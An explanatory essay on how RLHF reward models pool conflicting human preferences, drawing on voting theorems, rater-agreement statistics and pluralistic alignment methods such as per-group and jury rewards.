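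In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different replies as the same, and the other from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. A more detailed representation of the replies reduces the first part but can expose more cycles, in which the pool prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In tests with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so a more detailed reward model can be a worse summary of a divided pool.

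### Weak preferences and conflicting preferences

A reward gap of 0.41 could come from a pool in which everybody slightly prefers the warm reply and would choose it 60 percent of the time, or from one in which 60 percent of people would always choose it and 40 percent never would. A chatbot that always gives the warm reply would mildly disappoint people now and then in the first pool, but would override 40 percent of them every time in the second. A developer could tell the two pools apart by asking each annotator the same question several times, but not by looking at the reward gap. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that once a developer drops annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same voting percentages.

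Votes also leave out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather see something else. Suppose the information costs 80 percent of users 1 point of benefit each, and gives the other 20 percent 20 points each. Showing it produces an average gain of

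0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points.

But if each user votes in their own interest, the fitted reward for showing it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out. The gap would be the same even if poorer students gained 1,000 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks outputs by average benefit if raters' differences from the average follow the same pattern for every output and are independent from one output to the next. This assumption is reasonable when the differences are mostly noise, but it fails for information about the Pell Grant, on which users differ far more than they do on ordinary advice. They also show that, in general, no method can reliably recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many it has.

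Ignoring intensity can also be an advantage, because giving extra weight to strong feelings would give more influence to fanatics and to anyone willing to exaggerate.

Ratings can conflict because raters were asked different questions, as well as because the raters themselves differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They fitted one reward model to each half and a third to the full dataset. They tested how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

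| Comparisons used | Harmful reply preferred | Correct about which ordinary reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 percent | 49.5 percent |
| Both | 25.1 percent | 68.2 percent |

The pooled model is a compromise. It kept most of the accuracy about helpfulness and halved the preference for harmful replies, but it still scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the tests, far more often than the model fitted to harmlessness alone. A developer who looked only at the pooled scores couldn't tell whether a reply with a middling score was mediocre in both respects or very helpful but dangerous.

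### Which voting theorems apply

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking. If people may have any rankings, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- When everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person always decides the outcome.

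*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem to RLHF. Under the conditions of the Borda result, the pooled reward fails the second requirement, because adding C changed the order of A and B. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between only two replies, where majority rule meets all the requirements.

Arrow's result also doesn't apply if people's preferences are limited in certain ways. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives single-peaked preferences as an example. Preferences about length are single-peaked if each person has an ideal length and likes replies less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of such voters, majority preferences never form a cycle. The preferences over the long, medium and short replies are single-peaked, and majority rule would pick the long one. The pooled reward is still highest for the medium one, so single-peaked preferences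 don't solve the problem unless the developer also changes how it combines them.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result: somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences if at least three options can win, people may have any rankings, chance plays no part and no one person decides the outcome. In the example, the 60 percent who like long replies (A) could pretend to prefer the short reply (C) to the medium one (B). B's average would fall to 40 percent, C's would rise to 50, and A would win with 60. These voters would need to know roughly how the others will vote and to care about the result, which is unlikely for contractors judging scattered pairs but more likely for political groups that a developer invites to help set its chatbot's policies.

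Amartya Sen showed that if people may have any preferences, no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also guarantee at least two people the final say over some choice of their own. This matters only if a developer promises individuals such control, which developers don't do in ordinary annotation.

All these theorems describe voters choosing from a fixed list. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that differences between voting and RLHF affect how such results apply to RLHF. In RLHF, a few raters judge a tiny share of the possible replies, and the reward model estimates scores for the rest. Proofs about complete rankings can show that a problem is possible, but developers have to check their own data to see whether it occurs.

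### Pooling as a workable compromise

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates so many principles of fair voting. They answer that developers usually have at most one person judge each pair of replies. They prove that when this holds and one reply wins all its comparisons, the fitted reward ranks it first.

Having only one judge per pair weakens this defense, because the "majority" is then a single person. The guarantee covers only the recorded votes, which may differ from the pool's majority opinion. If a different random rater judged each pair in the example, A would win both its comparisons only 36 percent of the time. B would win both of its comparisons 40 percent of the time, and the votes would form a cycle in the remaining 24 percent.

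Their other proposal does respect the pool's majority. When several people judge each pair, the developer replaces their votes with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward. Replies then rank by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first with two wins, B second with one and C last with none. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that many prominent projects already reduce votes this way. But Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes far more labelers and data. It also treats a 51–49 vote the same as a unanimous one, which adds to the amplification.

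Another defense of pooling is based on average benefit instead of majorities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, object that pooling builds a reward for a "mythical" representative user. They measure how far the result can fall short of the best achievable average for real users. In their model, people value replies between 0 and 1 and choose between them with some randomness. Suppose each person makes one comparison, and someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time. Then no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best average. Some of the loss therefore comes from the limits of comparisons, not from pooled rewards in particular. They also find that RLHF can do far worse than this limit, with losses that grow exponentially as people's choices become less random.

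Oko, Ulichney and colleagues counter in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential losses come from a mismatch between the replies raters compare and those the starting model writes. When the two match and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. They conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users differ, and that a mismatch causes only moderate losses unless it is extreme.

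This guarantee gives developers a good reason to collect comparisons of the starting model's own replies, even though that model's habits will then influence which reply wins. It is also the best theoretical support for pooling as a compromise. But it covers the average over all users in the worst case, and a constant-factor loss can still be large. A chatbot could meet the guarantee while giving the same minority of users replies they dislike on every prompt.

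## What to do when a group disagrees

A developer whose raters fail a test of agreement can discard some of the ratings, split the raters into smaller groups, or publish the disagreement as a finding. It can also train on the ratings without pooling them, or keep the pooled reward but stop calling it a shared value. The right choice depends on why the raters disagree.

### Finding the cause

Nijstad and colleagues recommend three steps to researchers who expected agreement and didn't find it. The researchers first check whether each group's answers are scattered or form separate peaks, which is Chan's distinction between low agreement and high disagreement. Then they look for features that predict which groups agree, such as the group's size, how long its members have worked together and how much they differ. Finally, they try to predict which members depart from their group's average, as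 a newcomer or the only woman on an otherwise male team might.

The first step requires no statistical test for Group Y, in which five raters scored a reply 1 and five scored it 5. Ten people choosing scores at random would produce that exact split less than once in 30,000 tries, so the two peaks are real.

The second step is harder, because three groups of raters are too few to show what makes a group agree. The developer can compare replies instead of groups. If Y's raters also split over other sympathetic replies but agree about recipes and dosages, they probably disagree about tone.

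In the third step, the direction of each rater's deviation is informative but its size isn't, because everyone in Y is exactly two points from the mean. If all five raters who answered 1 came from a vendor whose instructions penalize emotional language, the developer should correct the instructions and ask again. But if the five are nurses who think the reply would make a panicking person worse, better instructions won't remove the disagreement.

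Such explanations are easy to find by chance. A trait shared by five of ten raters will match an unrelated 5–5 split perfectly about once in 126 times. A developer who checks 20 unrelated traits has about a 15 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match, so it should test any explanation on new raters. It should also repeat some questions, since inconsistent raters can look like dissenters.

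Sometimes one person causes the low agreement. Nijstad and colleagues give the example of a team in which one member reports feeling much less safe to speak up than the others, perhaps because the team has excluded that person. The pharmacist who gave the medication reply a 1 is a similar case, and the developer should read the pharmacist's reasons before doing anything else.

### Splitting the group

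LeBreton and colleagues proposed an index for groups that contain camps, r_wg(p), which O'Neill describes. The researcher calculates the variance inside each subgroup, averages these variances in proportion to the subgroups' sizes, and puts the average into the usual formula. For two subgroups with n₁ and n₂ raters,

r_wg(p) = 1 − [(n₁s₁² + n₂s₂²)/(n₁ + n₂)]/σ²

Both halves of group Y are unanimous, so each has a variance of zero and r_wg(p) is 1, although r_wg for the whole group was −1.22. The value of 1 measures agreement within each half, so reporting it as the agreement of all ten raters would be badly misleading.

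Averaging the subgroups' variances makes sense only if the variances are similar. Suppose one subgroup answers 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the other answers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their variances are 0.2 and 3.3, which give an r_wg(p) of 0.13. This value describes neither subgroup, since their separate values are 0.90 and −0.65. O'Neill recommends comparing the variances with an F-test and reporting separate values if they differ. With five raters in each subgroup, the larger variance must be almost ten times the smaller before the test detects a difference, so a developer with small subgroups should report separate values even if the test finds none.

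O'Neill also warns that because researchers can seldom predict subgroups, the ones they find may be due to chance. The earlier group of ten, whose scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, had an r_wg of −0.11. Putting the five lowest scores in one subgroup and the five highest in the other gives an r_wg(p) of 0.65. When annotators vote between two replies, grouping them by their vote always produces perfect agreement within each subgroup.

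A developer therefore needs to define the subgroups without using the ratings it is testing. It could use a characteristic it chose in advance, or sort raters by their choices on half of the comparisons and measure agreement on the other half. If raters within each subgroup agree with one another, the developer can describe what each subgroup prefers. But each description depends on fewer people, and the developer still has to work out which subgroup a new user belongs to.

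### Dropping what raters disagree about

Some researchers remove groups that disagree. For example, a study by Chuang and others dropped every team with an r_wg below 0.50. Nijstad and colleagues, who cite that study, think this can be reasonable when only a few teams disagree badly and the researcher wants to describe a typical team.

Cole, Bedeian and colleagues (2011), in *Dispersion-Composition Models in Multilevel Research*, advise using all the data, including data from groups that disagree. Dropping those groups leaves fewer to analyze and narrows the range of agreement among the rest, which makes real relationships harder to detect. It also changes which groups the findings apply to. Cole and colleagues complain that published research on groups largely applies to groups that agree, because researchers have excluded the others.

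An annotation project that drops disputed comparisons has the same problem, made worse by agreements that happen by chance. Suppose three raters judge each of 1,000 comparisons. On 600 of them everyone prefers the same reply, and on the other 400, which concern tone, each rater is equally likely to choose either reply. Pairs of raters agree 80 percent of the time, which gives an r_wg of 0.60. If the developer keeps only the unanimous comparisons, r_wg rises to 1. About 100 of the tone comparisons survive, because three raters choosing at random agree a quarter of the time. A reward model trained on the remaining 700 comparisons will still have to score warm and blunt replies, but its only training data on tone will be those 100 chance agreements.

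Dropping an item is easier to defend when the item is faulty, for example because a reply failed to load or the question had two meanings. The developer should then say how many items it removed and why, and give the results with and without them.

### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote keeps every item but removes the dissenting judgments. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies this effect in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts. In the test set, 950 posts had mixed labels. On 405 of these, or 42.6 percent, all three annotators objected to the post but disagreed about whether it was hateful or only offensive. Keeping only the majority label discards one annotator's judgment on each of those 405 posts.

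Muhumuza and colleagues say that disagreement concentrates at this boundary, which is true in a limited sense. This boundary accounts for 42.6 percent of disputes, compared with about a third if disputes were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels that can conflict. But in the other 57.4 percent, at least one annotator considered the post normal. The paper's significance test shows something slightly different, that disagreement was more common on offensive posts (67.9 percent) than on hateful ones (50.5 percent) or normal ones (35.5 percent).

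The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify the posts.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive posts in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1 percent | 57.9 percent | 0.710 |
| The share of votes for each label | 80.2 percent | 57.7 percent | 0.648 |
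| Each annotator's labels, with a separate component per annotator | 82.6 percent | 54.5 percent | 0.495 |

The model trained on majority labels was the most confident when it was wrong, so its users would get little warning that a post was contested.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the other methods fail, because they measure how often a model matched the majority. A model that had learned the dissenters' views perfectly would be marked wrong on every disputed post. One of the three annotators, picked at random, would match a 2–1 majority only two-thirds of the time. The third model also pools the annotators again, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, because it averages its components' predictions before choosing a label.

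Some evidence suggests that the disputes were not just careless reading. Annotators had marked the words that led them to their label. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the marked words overlapped by an average of 0.586 for pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, and 0.568 for pairs who agreed. People who disagreed therefore seem to have noticed the same words but used different thresholds for calling a post hateful rather than offensive.

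But with three annotators per post, the researchers can't tell a lasting difference in standards from a single mistake. HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators. The researchers tested one dataset and one kind of model, but no reward models, and they present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, which would at least show how far apart two annotators' ratings were. They also suggest recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts attack, and giving them fair pay, warnings and psychological support.

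### Reporting the spread as a result

Researchers who study climate strength try to explain the spread of answers or use it to predict other things. Cole and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of why the spread should matter, choosing an index (they favor the standard deviation), and keeping every group in the analysis. Groups with extreme averages have little room to vary, so an apparent effect of disagreement may really be an effect of the average. Cole and colleagues therefore also recommend checking how closely the spread and the average are related, controlling for the average, and testing for curved relationships before concluding that the two interact.

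Two of their examples show why the extra steps are worth taking. In one, 1,000 people in 79 work groups at a manufacturer rated how united their group was, and seven months later the researchers measured negative emotions in the groups. The average and the spread of the unity ratings had a correlation of −0.70, and the spread did not predict negative emotion once the researchers controlled for the average. At first, an interaction between the average and the spread seemed to explain another 10 percent of the differences in negative emotion, but that effect disappeared when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship.

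In the other example, 317 employees in 75 teams rated how actively their manager watched for mistakes and stepped in. The average and the spread were almost unrelated (0.07). Managers gave higher performance ratings to teams whose members disagreed more, even after the researchers controlled for the average. The average and the spread together explained 9 percent of the differences in performance. Their interaction explained another 8 percent, and it held up in the test for curves. Perhaps good managers step in more with the people who need it, in which case the employees disagreed because they had been treated differently. The study can't confirm this, but the researchers would have missed the finding if they had dropped the teams that disagreed.

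A developer could similarly test whether, among replies with the same average rating, those with a wider spread of ratings draw more complaints from users. It would need ratings on a scale, because in a two-option vote the share of votes for each option already determines the spread. It should also find out which annotators stopped taking part. Cole and colleagues cite evidence that groups look more united than they are when dissatisfied members don't answer, and annotators who find the material upsetting may be the ones who quit.

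For a group like Y, the developer should describe the two camps instead of reporting the spread. In either case, publishing the disagreement doesn't determine what a chatbot should write.

### A separate reward for each group

One way to train on disagreement is to fit a separate reward model to each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two different sets of tastes, and tested what happens when one reward model is fitted to all of them.

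| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8 percent | 70.4 percent |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8 percent | 48.8 percent |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4 percent | 45.2 percent |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6 percent | 42.0 percent |

When the minority was half the size of the majority, the model already predicted its choices no better than a coin toss.

The alternative method infers the groups from annotators' choices, so the developer doesn't need to know them in advance. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. During chatbot training, the method finds the group that currently has the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise it.

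GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbots' replies with those of the starting model. The new method's replies won 57.8 percent of the time when judged by one group's preferences and 55.6 percent when judged by the other's. A chatbot trained on a single reward fitted to a 10-to-1 mixture of the groups' data won 56.0 and 45.0 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the simulated annotators fell into two clearly distinct types. In another test, 80 percent of the preference data favored positive movie reviews and 20 percent favored short ones. The chatbot learned to write short, positive reviews, which satisfied both groups, but their preferences were compatible in a way that preferences for warmth and bluntness are not.

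Maximizing the lowest reward also assumes that the groups' scores are on the same scale, which annotators' choices between replies can't establish. Suppose group A's reward model scores warm replies 2 and blunt ones 0, while group B's scores them 0 and 1. If we ignore the penalty for departing from the starting model, the lowest average reward is highest when the chatbot is warm a third of the time. Adding 1 to both of group B's scores would predict exactly the same choices, because the predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, but the chatbot should now be warm two-thirds of the time. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale, which affects which group counts as worst off. The rule also ignores the size of each group, so a cluster of a few careless annotators could direct the training.

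*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares several ways of combining rewards from different groups. The researchers treated each country in an international opinion survey as a group and rewarded a small language model for predicting or ranking that country's answers. They combined the countries' rewards by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by using an adaptive mixture that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. The adaptive method reached about 0.99 on their fairness index for two ways of scoring the predictions, but the model had already scored between 0.83 and 0.98 before this training, which makes the result less impressive.

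The index measures only how equal the rewards are. Two countries with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 have an index of 0.92, while two with rewards of 0.4 have the maximum of 1, even though both are worse off than either of the first two. Similarly, in one of the study's settings, using the lowest reward evened out the countries' results but reduced the worst-served country's score. A developer that wants to help a minority should therefore look at the minority's own score.

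### Different replies for different groups

A single chatbot can avoid compromising between groups if it doesn't treat every user alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that trains one chatbot whose mixture of replies depends on the user's groups. The groups may overlap, so a user can be young, religious and Brazilian at once. For each group, the method looks for replies that no other fixed mixture would beat by much in a vote among the group's members.

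The researchers tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. They measured distortion, which is the average satisfaction a group could get from its best fixed mixture divided by the average it actually gets. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mixture. That group therefore got roughly 93 percent of the attainable satisfaction instead of 78 percent. The ratings reflected real tastes, but the task is much simpler than choosing a chatbot's replies.

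Their theory implies that splitting users into groups helps most when the members of each group agree. Members of the same demographic group often disagree. Suppose each person values one reply at 1 and all others at 0, and picks the favorite over another reply 99.3 percent of the time. With unlimited comparisons, a group in which 92 percent of members share a favorite is guaranteed about 87 percent of its best possible average value. An evenly divided group is guaranteed only about 40 percent, the same as without any group information.

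The developer must name the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to. Small groups also require more data. To get the same precision for a group that makes up 1 percent of users as for one that makes up 10 percent, the developer needs about ten times as many comparisons in total.

### Several rewards without named groups

Halpern and colleagues avoid naming groups because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, they train a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of models that score one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60 percent of raters prefer the warm reply, models with 60 percent of the weight should score it higher.

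The researchers train the first model on the raters' vote shares. They train each new model on the errors left by the earlier ones and readjust the weights. They tested this on four datasets, one with simulated preferences. On all four, sets of two to four models matched the votes more closely than any single model could if it always sided with one reply. The improvement leveled off at about six models.

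That comparison slightly favors the set of rewards, because an ordinary reward model can also express a 60 percent preference through the gap between two scores. The set's advantage is that a developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward, then show users several replies, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights. Picking at random would prevent training from turning a narrow majority's preference into the reply users almost always get.

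The models in the set do not correspond to actual groups of raters. Suppose half of a pool ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Raters split 50–50 on every pair, and B is nobody's favorite. In another pool, raters divide equally among all six possible rankings. They also split 50–50 on every pair, but B is the favorite of a third of them. A set of models can match the votes from either pool and still be wrong about how many people like B best. The method also needs several raters per comparison, which many datasets lack. The developer also has to decide what to do with models that differ sharply from the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that the developer can remove extreme models with a limited loss of calibration, but deciding which views are extreme is a value judgment.

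### A jury of individual rewards

A developer can also learn a separate reward function for each annotator. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a system that first learns a few components of preference that everyone shares. Each person's reward function is a weighted sum of those components, so the system then needs to learn only that person's weights. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons per person were enough to do this. To answer a prompt, the chatbot generates several replies, a jury of these reward functions ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

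Freedman tested the idea on simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with six components such as care, equality and respect for authority. The estimated rewards ranked pairs of replies in the same order as the true rewards 86 to 91 percent of the time. The system then held votes on three questions under four voting rules. Juries from a single century chose the same reply under every rule in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three.

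On gender equality, the mixed jury's decision depended on the voting rule. Two rules that rely on first choices picked the reply the sixteenth-century jury favored, while the Borda count and a rule based on pairwise majorities picked the one the twentieth-century jury favored. A developer therefore can't leave the choice of voting rule to an engineer as a technical detail, especially when the jury is divided.

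Freedman set the historical values by hand and gave the system the correct components, so the experiment demonstrates the procedure but provides little evidence about real people. In practice, the system could not represent a juror who cares about something missing from the components. Someone also has to choose the jurors. An advantage over a pooled reward is that outsiders can inspect the jury and the voting rule, and ask what a different jury would have decided.

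### Whose labels to collect

Developers also set weights when they decide whose judgments to pay for. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer that uses AI to predict most people's preferences and can afford human labels for only some comparisons. The cheapest way to raise average accuracy may neglect a group whose preferences the AI predicts badly. They prove this can happen even when the budget could meet every group's minimum requirement.

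Their method lets the developer give extra weight to a chosen group and to anyone whose preferences the training labels currently represent poorly. In the main experiment, members of the chosen group counted double. The extra weight for poorly represented people meant that a small improvement for someone with a label quality of 0.6 counted about 2.7 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.8.

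Models trained with true labels for 20 percent of comparisons recovered 75 to 86 percent of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The "people" were synthetic profiles, and the chosen group was a random tenth of them. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can carry out its priorities with relatively few true labels, but it doesn't show which priorities the developer should have.

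### Keeping the mean as a compromise

The developer can also keep the pooled reward but stop claiming that the raters share a value. It might write, "Sixty percent of our raters preferred warm replies to distressed users, and we made warmth the default." The developer would still need a reason for imposing the majority's preference on everyone else. It could argue, for example, that a chatbot must have some default tone, that the minority can change it in the settings, and that few people would be badly served before they changed it.

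The mean alone can't support that last reason, because it doesn't show whether anyone gave the lowest possible score, as half of group Y did. A developer that wants a compromise should therefore also look at the lowest scores. If it has only votes, it should ask the people who lost whether they could accept the winning reply.

It should also check what the trained chatbot does, because training can turn a 60–40 split into a reply that the chatbot gives almost every time. If the same people lose on every question, it is hardly more accurate to call the result a compromise than a shared value, and separate settings or rewards would serve those people better. If different people lose on different questions and find the replies acceptable, a pooled reward is a reasonable and much cheaper choice.
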